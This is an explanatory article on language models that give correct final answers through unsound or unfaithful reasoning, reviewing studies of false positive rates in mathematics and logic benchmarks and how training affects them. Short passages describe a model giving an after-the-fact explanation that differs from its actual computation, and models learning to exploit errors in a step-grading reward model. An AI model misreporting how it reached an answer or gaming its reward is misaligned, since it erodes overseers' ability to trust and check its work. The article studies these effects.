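# Right answers from wrong reasoning in language models, and whether later models have overcome it

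## How a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, and during training it learns its own strategies for answering questions rather than following rules they programmed. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that these strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word, and that the developers do not understand most of them. A right answer to a sum or a physics question therefore does not show how the model reached it. Since 2020, researchers have collected many cases in which the steps a model wrote down did not lead to the answer it gave.

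Early language models mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models do far better on many problems when they write the intermediate steps first. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. The model first received a solved problem about tennis balls as an example. When the example gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. These written steps are called the chain of thought. Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and most leading models are now reasoning models of this kind.

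Researchers measure how good a model is by counting how many questions with known answers it gets right. In mathematics they mostly use final-answer scoring, in which a program compares the last line of the solution with the answer key and ignores everything above it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) could score GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, by matching characters exactly, because every answer is a whole number. Checking the reasoning is harder because it takes a person who understands the problem and has time to read the solution.

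The price of the cheap method is the false positive: a solution whose final answer is correct but whose written reasoning is wrong or leaves out an essential step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, define the false positive rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of solutions with a correct final answer. Written as a probability:

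false positive rate = P(reasoning unsound | answer correct) = P(reasoning unsound and answer correct) / P(answer correct)

Reasoning is sound when each written step is correct and the steps together establish the answer. The false positive rate is the share of right answers whose reasoning is unsound, so wrong answers don't count toward it. A model that gets only one question in a hundred right has a false positive rate of zero if its reasoning on that question is sound. Uesato and colleagues call nearly the same quantity the trace error rate.

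### How an answer survives a bad derivation

Errors can cancel each other out. Someone who works out 25 × 12 as 25 × 10 = 240 plus 25 × 2 = 60 makes two mistakes but still gets the right total, 300.

Perhaps more often, an error does not affect the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and other models then looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of those 24, the answer did not depend on the false step. The model had corrected it, made it while exploring, or made it in a side remark, or it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested conclusion.

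The other two were luck. One question asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin moves up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The model answered "down" because it argued that an amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, because the mute adds mass. When a question allows only two answers, a bad argument has a fair chance of reaching the right one, which is one reason researchers who care about reasoning avoid such questions.

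A model's training text may also have included the question and its answer. The model can then produce the answer from memory, regardless of the reasoning it writes first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives such memorised knowledge as a reason why models still reach the right result in multi-step mathematics problems despite flawed working.

A right answer can also come from a rule inferred from too few cases. Suppose you mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at one spot inside the circle. One point gives one region, two points give two, three give four, and four give eight. Someone who concludes that the number doubles with each added point will correctly answer 16 for five points. For six points, the same rule gives 32, but there are only 31 regions.

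Suppose a model is asked how many apples there are in two bags of two apples each, and it adds the two numbers in the question. It gets 2 + 2 = 4, which is correct. If it uses the same method for three bags of two, it gets 3 + 2 = 5, but the right answer is 6. The method was wrong both times, but the first answer was right because adding 2 and 2 gives the same result as multiplying them. This is the only pair of positive whole numbers for which that is true, because a + b = ab is the same equation as (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1, which forces both numbers to be 2.

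This is why critics alter problems. But an alteration exposes a faulty method only if that method and the correct one give different answers to the new version, so replacing the apples with pears would not have exposed the fault.

### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

Suppose the model that adds had written "2 × 2 = 4" above its answer. The written reasoning would be correct, but it would not be how the model reached the answer. Reasoning is called faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer, so correct reasoning can still be unfaithful.

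Anthropic found a real case by looking inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got the result, the model described the method that schools teach, with the carried one. As an account of why 36 + 59 = 95 that is flawless. It is not what happened in the model. (This was an explanation after the answer, not a chain of thought before it, but the two can come apart from the computation in the same way.)

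Conversely, it is easy to construct a written step that is faithful but wrong. Suppose a model writes its reasoning for the three bags as a line of code, "3 + 2", and a separate program runs the line and returns 5. The step is wrong, but it is faithful because the answer comes only from it. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the properties one may want in a chain of thought, but they do not strictly require it for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning correctly.

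A chain of reasoning can be unsound and also omit computation that led to the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. It incorrectly calculates the third side as 16, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without acknowledging a correction. Its answer, 30, is right, but following the written steps would give 33. The 13 must have come from some computation that the chain leaves out.

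Researchers do not always distinguish unfaithful reasoning from unsound reasoning. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts a chain as unfaithful if it is wrong but leads to a right answer, or is right but leads to a wrong one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. Under the first, reasoning is faithful if it matches the correct chain, which is close to what soundness means here. The second is stricter and requires that when an experimenter changes an intermediate step, the rest of the chain follows from the changed step. Only the second distinguishes a chain that produces the answer from one that merely accompanies it. A published figure for "unfaithful" reasoning may therefore be a count of unsound reasoning, so the reader has to check how the researchers measured it.

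Whether the written reasoning or the model's internal method matters more depends on the use. If a competent checker finds every step of a model's proof correct, the theorem is proved, regardless of how the model produced the proof. Sound written reasoning is less helpful for predicting how the model will do on the next question, because that depends on the method the model uses internally.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

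Reasoning models gain much of their skill from a stage of training in which they attempt problems and receive rewards. In final-answer training, the reward depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and notes that it does not show which step caused the success or failure. Step feedback, also called process supervision, judges each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a second model on the labels to pick out good solutions.

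Final-answer training rewards a right answer reached through wrong reasoning exactly as much as a sound solution. For this reason, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. Feedback on each step has a different weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that another trained model usually judges the steps, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Final-answer training may still improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, so rewarding right answers favours sound chains on average.

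### Two meanings of "overcome"

Two hypothetical models each attempt a hundred problems. The first answers 60 correctly, with a false positive rate of 10%, and the second answers 90 correctly, with a false positive rate of 20%.

| Out of 100 problems | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 54 | 72 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 10 |

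The first row is 60 × 0.9 for the first model and 90 × 0.8 for the second. Wen and colleagues want researchers to report this figure, since their measure counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. By that measure the second model is clearly better, and it would fall behind the first only if its false positive rate passed 40%. But someone who relies on the reasoning behind one of its right answers has a one in five chance of finding that reasoning wrong, compared with one in ten for the first model.

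So "later models have overcome the problem" can mean that they solve more problems with sound reasoning, or that a smaller share of their right answers lacks support. Here the second model solves more problems with sound reasoning, but the share of its right answers that lacks support is no smaller.

The false positive rate can rise even if the second model reasons no worse on the problems the first one solved. Suppose it handles the first model's 60 problems just as the first did, with 6 false positives, and also gets 30 harder ones right, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. It then has 18 false positives among 90 right answers, or 20%, up from 10%. This pattern is realistic because Wang and colleagues found that the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct rose with the difficulty of the problems.

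For the same reason, rates from different question sets cannot be compared directly. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen-2.5-7B used flawed reasoning for 62.7% of its right answers on GSM8K and 83.8% on HotpotQA, which depends more on factual knowledge. If the first figure had come from an older model and the second from a newer one, the difference would have looked like a decline in reasoning.

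The rate also depends on what counts as wrong reasoning. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, it is about 16% (24 of 154) if any false step counts and about 1% (2 of 154) if only a failure in the supporting argument counts. They count harmless slips as false steps but not omitted proofs. Wang and colleagues treat a missing essential step as an error and let their markers overlook slips that do not affect the answer. Rates for different models can be meaningfully compared only if the questions and marking rules were the same.

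### The brittleness critique and the reply

Critics of language models have built a general argument on their odd mistakes. It differs in wording from one critic to another, but its usual form is roughly this:

1. A model answers many questions of some kind correctly, and then fails on an easy or slightly altered question of the same kind.
2. A system that applied a sound method to the first questions would not fail on the altered one, because the method covers both.
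3. So the earlier successes did not come from a sound method. They came from matching the question to patterns in the training text.
4. Pattern matching fails when the pattern changes.
5. So the model's right answers give little reason to trust it on questions unlike those it has already met.

Several researchers defend versions of this in the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google frames the demand in terms of premise 2, saying that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is concerned with trust, which she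 says requires "the right answer for the right reason".

The argument is weakest in the step from premise 2 to premise 3. A single failure may be a slip in carrying out a sound method, which also happens to people who can multiply. A model may also use a sound method on some questions and a shortcut on others, so a failure on one question is little evidence of how it got the others right. The argument is stronger when the failures are systematic. The model that adds, for example, would answer 5 for three bags of two every time, and we can predict which other questions it will get wrong.

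Some people dispute the conclusion drawn from published failures by pointing to newer models. A later model answers the same questions correctly, and since it is the same general kind of system with more or different training, they argue that the failures belonged to a particular model and not to the kind. The blogger Scott Alexander replied this way to Gary Marcus, a critic who had published failures of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the Quanta Magazine essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gives the same reply to a set of failures that Apple researchers published in 2025. He dismisses them as the product of a training quirk in models now obsolete, and adds, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue."

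Where the retest supports him, it shows that anyone who inferred from the old failures that no language model would ever answer such questions correctly was wrong. But premise 3 was about how models reach their right answers, and a retest that scores only answers produces more right answers without showing how the models reached them.

Suppose a newer model correctly answers 6 when asked how many apples are in three bags of two. It may have learned to multiply. It may have seen the question in its training text, since a published failure usually appears with the correct answer beside it. Or it may be using a new faulty method. Final-answer scoring gives the same mark in all three cases. One such faulty method is to double the larger number in the question, which gives the right answers for two bags of two and three bags of two, but gives 6 instead of 9 for three bags of three.

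Testing a model on rebuilt questions, with new numbers and wording, rules out memorised answers and catches some of the substitute methods. The more varied the changes, the fewer faulty methods can pass them all, so a long run of right answers on new variants is real, though indirect, evidence of a sound method. Direct evidence about the written reasoning requires reading it, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, Quanta Magazine reports. Outside markers usually get the solution the model presents or a summary of the chain. They can judge whether that text is sound, but it is much harder for them to establish whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

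## School mathematics problems, 2022

The models of 2022 wrote out their chains of thought in full, and three research teams at Google and DeepMind checked some of them by hand. Each team took mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, picked solutions that had reached it, and read through the steps. The rates below do not carry over to current models, which answer nearly all of the easier problems correctly.

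### Fifty right answers from LaMDA

Wei and colleagues studied LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. With worked examples in its prompt, LaMDA solved 14.3% of the GSM8K word problems. The researchers drew 50 of its right answers at random and checked the logic and arithmetic of each. In the main text of their paper, they report that LaMDA reached two of the 50 by coincidence, but in the appendix they report only one. The count of two fits better, because they also list five chains of reasoning with smaller flaws and give a total of seven imperfect chains.

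The lucky answer was to a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. A third of them go swimming, another third go into a cave to eat, and the solver must find how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that a third of 36 is 12, calculated the second third as 12 again, and answered 12 without subtracting anything. The correct calculation, 36 − 12 − 12, also gives 12, but only because the penguins split into three equal groups. If a quarter had gone swimming and another quarter had gone to eat, 9 penguins would have left in each group and 18 would have stayed, but giving the last number calculated would have produced the answer 9.

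LaMDA's wrong answers contain the same fault. In one problem, a cook must read a recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. LaMDA calculated 40 for the second recipe and gave that as the answer, without adding the first 20. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers, and in 22% of them the only error other than arithmetic was a single missing step. LaMDA's penguin answer contained this ordinary error too, but there it happened not to change the result.

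The count is low partly because the marking was generous. In another problem, guests leave 14 of 40 pieces of pie, and the question is how many they took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 and left 26, and answered 26. It had swapped the two quantities, but 40 − 14 is 26 either way. Wei and colleagues noted the swap and still counted the logic as correct. They did the same with a solution that subtracted a third of 60 workers by writing "60 − 1/3 = 40". A marker who rejected every false statement would reject four of the five chains with minor flaws, raising the false positive rate from 2–4% to 10–12%. The sample is also small, and one or two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to more than 10%.

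Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that the low rate of lucky answers applies to other kinds of question. They think it was low because a solver that has to produce a number seldom hits the right one by coincidence, and they expect many more lucky answers on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model can soundly solve 20 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 80. It would guess about 40 of those correctly if they were yes/no questions, but very few if it had to produce a number.

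| Kind of question | Lucky right answers | All right answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Five options | 16 | 36 | 44% |
| Free answer, 1 guess in 100 succeeds | 0.8 | 20.8 | 4% |

The model's ability is the same in every row. LaMDA's actual results include a case that may be even worse. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, it scored 20.6% with a chain of thought, and blind guessing would score 20%, so most of its right answers could have been luck. Wei and colleagues left reading such chains to later work.

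On GSM8K, the written steps contributed to the answers. When the examples in the prompt put the reasoning after the answer, LaMDA solved 6.1% of the problems, about the same as the 6.5% it solved with no reasoning. When it was asked to write a row of dots before the answer, to give it the same room for computation, it solved 6.4%. These comparisons cannot show that any single chain of reasoning was faithful, but they make it unlikely that LaMDA reached most of its right answers without using the written steps.

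### Which errors disappeared in a larger model

Wei and colleagues studied PaLM, a newer Google model, to see what a larger model does better. They read 45 wrong answers from the version with 62 billion parameters. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them and left out one step in 18. The remaining 7 had various other errors, including invented facts and repetitive text. The version with 540 billion parameters corrected a substantial share of each group.

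In one example, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted the wire's length to 48 inches and divided by 6, which gives 8. In another, the smaller model added up a grocery bill but left out the tip, which the larger one included. The larger model answered 56.9% of GSM8K problems correctly, up from 29.9% for the smaller one.

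This was a small retest of the kind that defenders of language models rely on. Like most retests, it started from problems the smaller model had failed, so the larger model could only match it or do better. The researchers also did not report checking whether the larger model reached its right answers by luck, which leaves open whether those answers rested on better reasoning. The retest is good evidence that misunderstandings and missing steps became less common with size, though Wei and colleagues point out that larger models usually also receive more training computation, so size may not be the whole cause.

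### Minerva and the effect of difficulty

GSM8K-style word problems need only a few steps of arithmetic. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested models on harder problems from MATH, a set of 12,000 school competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The models, called Minerva, were versions of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematical content. Minerva 62B, the middle size, answered 27.6% of the test problems correctly in a single attempt.

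For 100 questions, 20 at each level, the researchers read the solutions by hand and counted the false positives.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average is lower than the figures in the middle of the row because the researchers weighted each level by how often Minerva's answers were right, and they were right far more often on the easy levels.

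The figure for each level is rough because it probably comes from only 20 right answers. Each figure is a multiple of 5% or below 5%, which fits a sample of that size. The 30% at level 5 would then be six false positives in 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 54%. The overall rise is better supported, since levels 1 to 3 would have had two false positives among 60 right answers, and levels 4 and 5 would have had nine among 40.

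To check whether Minerva had memorised the problems, Lewkowycz and colleagues also changed the wording or numbers of 20 problems it had solved. Minerva did not do clearly better on the originals. It therefore probably did not get most of its right answers from memory, although 20 problems is a small test compared with the altered versions that researchers built from 2024 on.

### Why many attempts let in more false positives

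A model that writes its solutions with some randomness can attempt the same problem many times. Majority voting grades only the most common final answer, while pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts has the right answer. With 256 attempts per problem, Minerva 62B scored 43.4% by majority voting and 84.5% by pass@256.

Pass@k favours luck. Suppose a model has no idea how to solve a problem, but each attempt has a probability q of landing on the right answer anyway. The chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

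1 − (1 − q)^k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of reaching that answer by accident, 256 attempts will succeed 92% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they will succeed 23% of the time. Majority voting is much less vulnerable to such accidents, because an answer that appears in one attempt out of a hundred will normally lose to a more common wrong one. Wang and colleagues later found the same weakness of pass@k in models released in 2024, and found that drawing more attempts and selecting among them did not lower the false positive rate.

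To estimate how often Minerva reached right answers through wrong reasoning, Lewkowycz and colleagues chose problems where they expected lucky answers to be most common. These were the 270 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and exactly one of the 256 attempts had the right answer. They read 25 of those correct attempts. One of the problems asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The list has 226 numbers and four of them are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva instead cubed the two ends of the list, getting 15,625 and 15,625,000, gave their logarithms as 4 and 7, calculated 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and concluded that there were four cubes. The rest of the solution was correct, so it reached 222.

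In another problem, a gardener waters a cactus every 9 days and feeds it every 60 days. He did both last Tuesday, and the problem asks on which weekday he will next do both. The answer is Sunday, 180 days later. Minerva wrote 90 days, which would be a Monday, but further mistakes in the next lines led it to Sunday. Because there are only seven weekdays, a model can reach the right answer by luck nearly as easily as on a multiple-choice question.

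The researchers put the false positive rate in this group at roughly 30% and used it to correct the score. Out of every 100 problems, Minerva solved about 43 by majority vote, with a false positive rate of 8%, and another 41 only under the looser rule. That gives

43 × 0.92 + 41 × 0.70 ≈ 68

which is why they put the true score at more than 68%. (In the appendix they print 65% for the same sum, apparently by a slip.) They wrote "more than" because they had applied the rate from the most doubtful successes to all 41 problems. On most of those problems several attempts had the right answer, so there were more chances that one of them was sound.

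The 30% figure is a judgment that depends on which flaws count. Of the 25 solutions, two were false positives on questions with a diagram, which the model had to read from drawing code. Four clearly used a wrong method, four had the right approach with a minor mistake, four skipped steps, and eleven were correct. The rate is 24% if only the first six count, 40% if the minor mistakes are added, and 56% if the skipped steps are added too. At 40%, the corrected score would be about 64%.

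At least one solution also went into the wrong pile. The problem was to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva treated the first factor as 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the second as 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and multiplied them to get 0.09, which is right. Lewkowycz and colleagues print this as a correct solution that explains too little. But the first factor is really about 0.80 and the second about 0.11. The two errors cancel because of an identity:

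sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) = sin²x − sin²y = (sin x + sin y)(sin x − sin y)

Because the identity holds for all x and y, Minerva's false rule always gives the right product. Changing the numbers in the question would therefore not have exposed the error, but asking for the first factor alone would have. If mathematically trained readers can miss such a case, hand counts of false positives are more likely to be too low than too high.

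### The small Minerva and the larger one

Lewkowycz and colleagues compared Minerva 62B with an 8-billion-parameter version on 216 problems. They chose problems on which each model had a fairly clear top answer (at least 15% of the votes) and exactly one of the two was right. The larger model was right on 201 and the smaller on 15. Of the smaller model's 201 errors, 82 came from faulty reasoning, 70 from faulty calculation, 22 from misunderstanding the question, 16 from relying on a false fact, and 11 from other causes.

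In a typical problem, the models had to find n when √400 = √81 + √n. The smaller model dropped the root signs, wrote 400 = 81 + n, and answered 319. The larger model simplified the equation to 20 = 9 + √n and correctly answered 121. Lewkowycz and colleagues conclude that the larger model kept most of the smaller one's skills and was better at reasoning and calculation.

The evidence for that conclusion is mostly final answers, and one of the examples shows why this matters. A basketball player doubles her free throws at every practice and makes 48 at the fifth. Asked how many she made at the first, the smaller model halved 48 once and answered 24. The larger model let n stand for the first practice and wrote 48 = 2 · n, then 48 = 2 · 2 · n, and so on up to 48 = 2⁴ · n, which gave the correct answer, 3. Only the last of these equations is true for n = 3. A reader can guess what the model meant,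 but the lines as written contradict one another. The larger model gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody measured the smaller model's false positive rate (the share of its right answers that came with wrong reasoning), so the comparison cannot show whether the larger model's right answers were more often supported by sound reasoning.

### Marking every step

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, studied how a model's training affects the soundness of the reasoning behind its right answers. They trained a language model of 70 billion parameters in several ways on GSM8K. For each of ten systems, hired raters went through 200 solutions with a correct final answer and marked the first step with a major mistake, if any. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Two raters marked each solution, and both could see a reference solution.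 Only 21 of 91 candidates had passed the qualifying test.

Some of the systems learned by imitating the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. Others received final-answer training, in which the model writes many solutions to each problem and trains on those that end in the right answer. The researchers applied this training both to a model that had already imitated worked solutions and to one that had seen only five examples in its prompt.

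At test time, every system wrote 96 solutions per problem. Some systems chose the final answer by majority vote, then picked a random solution that reached it. The others used a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions, to choose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score and then the best-scoring solution that reached it. The researchers trained one reward model on final answers and another on people's judgments of the steps. In the last three rows of the table, the reward model also selected the solutions or steps that the system trained on.

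| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | False positive rate | Rater range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Worked solutions, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Five examples, then final-answer training | Final-answer reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
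| Worked solutions, then final-answer training | Final-answer reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Worked solutions | Final-answer reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Worked solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Five examples, then final-answer reward model | Final-answer reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final-answer reward model | Final-answer reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
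| Worked solutions, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

The first and third systems got nearly the same number of answers wrong, so scoring only final answers would have rated them almost equal. But 19.8% of the first system's right answers contained a major mistake, against 11.4% for the third. Rewarding final answers does not seem to damage reasoning in itself. As the second row shows, adding final-answer training to a model that had already imitated worked solutions changed the false positive rate from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The first system probably did worse because it had hardly ever seen a proper solution and its training never required it to produce one.

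In one problem, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows, and she has 80 feet left to row. The system divided 2 by 10 and wrote that the boat took on 0.2 litres for every ten feet, when that is the amount for one foot. It then miscalculated 80 × 0.2 as 1.6 and wrote that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, but gave its final answer as 16, which is correct but does not follow from the previous line.

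### How far the raters agreed

The lower end of each range in the table counts only the solutions in which both raters found a major mistake, and the upper end counts those in which at least one did. For the first system, only one rater found a major mistake in three quarters of the flagged solutions. The system with the best average, 3.4%, had no solutions that both raters flagged.

Across all the systems, the two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions. But most solutions were fine, so two careless raters who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually has an obvious bad step, whereas a mistake that leaves the answer intact can be subtle. Some of the verdicts were also wrong. Uesato and colleagues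 printed five rejected solutions, picked at random, and would have accepted one themselves because a rater had objected only to a blank line.

The best systems range from 3.4% to 3.8%, and the differences among them are therefore meaningless. The large differences are more reliable. The first system does worse than the third whether one counts only the mistakes that both raters saw (7.9% against 4.8%) or all the mistakes that either rater saw (31.7% against 18.0%).

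Uesato and colleagues present their best result as an improvement on earlier work, from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% is their figure for PaLM 540B with worked examples in its prompt, and it is much less reliable than their other figures. PaLM was not among the ten systems their raters marked, and they give no range for the figure. They attribute it to earlier papers, including one by Wei and colleagues, who counted seven imperfect chains of reasoning in 50, exactly 14%. If the figure comes from that count, it describes LaMDA, not PaLM, and includes minor flaws that Wei and colleagues did not consider wrong. The comparisons within the table are a better guide to what training can do.

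### Why a judge of answers learned to judge steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on final answers alone to predict, at each step of a solution, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The least expected result was that its predictions agreed 85% of the time with people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with final-answer labels, the kind it had trained on.

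The reward model probably judged the steps because that was the easier way to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. To know for certain, it would have to solve the problem itself. If it can't, the best available clue is whether the steps so far make sense, since correct steps lead to the right answer more often than incorrect ones. This clue can mislead in any single solution, because a late mistake can make the answer wrong after a good start, but it improves the model's predictions over thousands of solutions.

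The false positive rates support this explanation. The raters graded only solutions with right answers. A reward model that recognised only right answers would have no basis for preferring one of these solutions to another, so using it to choose solutions should not have made their reasoning any sounder. But for the model trained to imitate worked solutions, the false positive rate fell from 11.4% with a majority vote to 4.4% with this reward model.

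The same effect helped in training. The system that had started from five examples and trained directly on final answers had a false positive rate of 12.4% even when the reward model chose its solutions. The rate was 5.5% when the reward model also selected its training solutions. Apart from the five examples, nobody had shown this system a correct step or told it which steps were wrong. Uesato and colleagues therefore conclude that sound reasoning requires either people's judgments of steps or a reward model that imitates those judgments.

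They doubt that the result extends far beyond mathematics, because it depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. This is true of arithmetic word problems but much less true of tasks such as persuading a user to give a high rating. By the same reasoning, the method should work less well on questions with few possible answers, where wrong steps often still lead to the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, GPT-4, and the harder MATH problems, and the reward model trained on steps was clearly better at picking out solutions with right answers. In a controlled test with smaller models, they replaced the automatic check of final answers with their best step-trained reward model's verdict on the whole solution. Reward models trained on these verdicts did better than those trained on the automatic check, which they attribute to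 the automatic check having marked some unsound solutions as correct. They scored everything by final answers, so the experiment cannot show how many of the chosen solutions were sound. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still cites the two studies as the origin of the finding that step labels often reveal errors that checking final answers misses.

### What was rare and what was systematic

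In 2022, right answers from wrong reasoning were uncommon on easy problems where the model had to produce the number itself. LaMDA, the weakest of these models, had one of the lowest rates, probably because the 14% of problems it solved were the easiest. Even in models that failed most of the test, most of these right answers came with steps that supported them, which is a problem for the general brittleness critique.

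Unsupported answers were predictably more common on harder problems and in systems trained on few correct steps and without feedback on the steps they wrote. Because difficulty matters, a fair comparison of false positive rates has to hold it constant. Uesato and colleagues did this when comparing ways of training one model, but none of the three teams did it when comparing an older model with its successor.

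## Logic and arithmetic in which every step can be checked, 2022 to 2026

The people who marked school mathematics solutions in 2022 often disagreed about whether the reasoning behind a right answer contained a mistake. In logic and long multiplication, a program can check each step against fixed rules, which avoids much of this disagreement. A program can also generate as many new problems as needed, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the problems are artificial, and a model may reason better or worse on other kinds of problem.

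### Proofs about invented creatures

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions generated by a program. The program first makes a chain of three to ten categories, in which every member of one category also belongs to the next, and gives some of the categories a property. It then places a named individual in one category, follows the chain until the proof has the required length, and writes the result in simple English. Many of the problems use invented names such as "wumpus", so that the model cannot rely on facts about cats or mammals learned in training.

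A short problem of this kind might read:

> Every blick is a dorp. Every dorp is a fendle. Every dorp is not loud. Every mip is loud. Max is a blick. True or false: Max is loud.

In the full proof, Max is a blick and every blick is a dorp, so Max is a dorp. No dorp is loud, so Max is not loud. The answer is "False".

The sentence about mips has nothing to do with Max, but without it, "loud" would appear in only one sentence of the problem, and a solver could answer by checking whether that sentence contained "not". When Saparov and He left such sentences out, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback, gave the right answer almost every time.

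In the experiments, the model was given eight solved problems and then wrote a proof and an answer for a ninth. The grammar is so simple that a program can translate each sentence of the model's proof back into logic and check whether it follows from what came before.

### Skipped steps and false steps

Saparov and He compared several ways of scoring the same output. Label accuracy, a form of final-answer scoring, is the share of problems for which the model gave the right "True" or "False". Strict proof accuracy is the share for which it wrote a proof like the one above, applying one rule at a time without skipping any steps.

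A proof can depart from that pattern without containing anything false. The model might go straight from "Max is a blick" to "Max is a dorp" without repeating that every blick is a dorp. Or it might combine two general rules to conclude that no blick is loud, and then apply this to Max. The more permissive measures allow one or both of these departures.

| Measure | Allows skipped steps | Allows merged rules |
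|---|---|---|
| Strict proof accuracy | No | No |
| "Skip" proof accuracy | Yes | No |
| Broad proof accuracy | No | Yes |
| Valid proof accuracy | Yes | Yes |

Over 48 experiments, most with 400 problems each, label accuracy tracked both strict and broad proof accuracy poorly. It tracked the two measures that allow skipped steps much better, and the most permissive one best. Much of the reasoning that the strict measure rejected was therefore missing a step.

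A few skipped steps are enough to fail many proofs. In the longest problems about invented categories, which need five applications of a rule, 2.4% of InstructGPT's steps skipped something. A complete proof of that length has eleven sentences. If the skips fell at random, the share of proofs with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.024)^11 ≈ 23%

The strict measure would reject all of these proofs, even if every sentence in them was true and followed from the problem. Such a proof is a false positive only if the missing step is essential, and here it usually isn't, because the problem states the missing rule.

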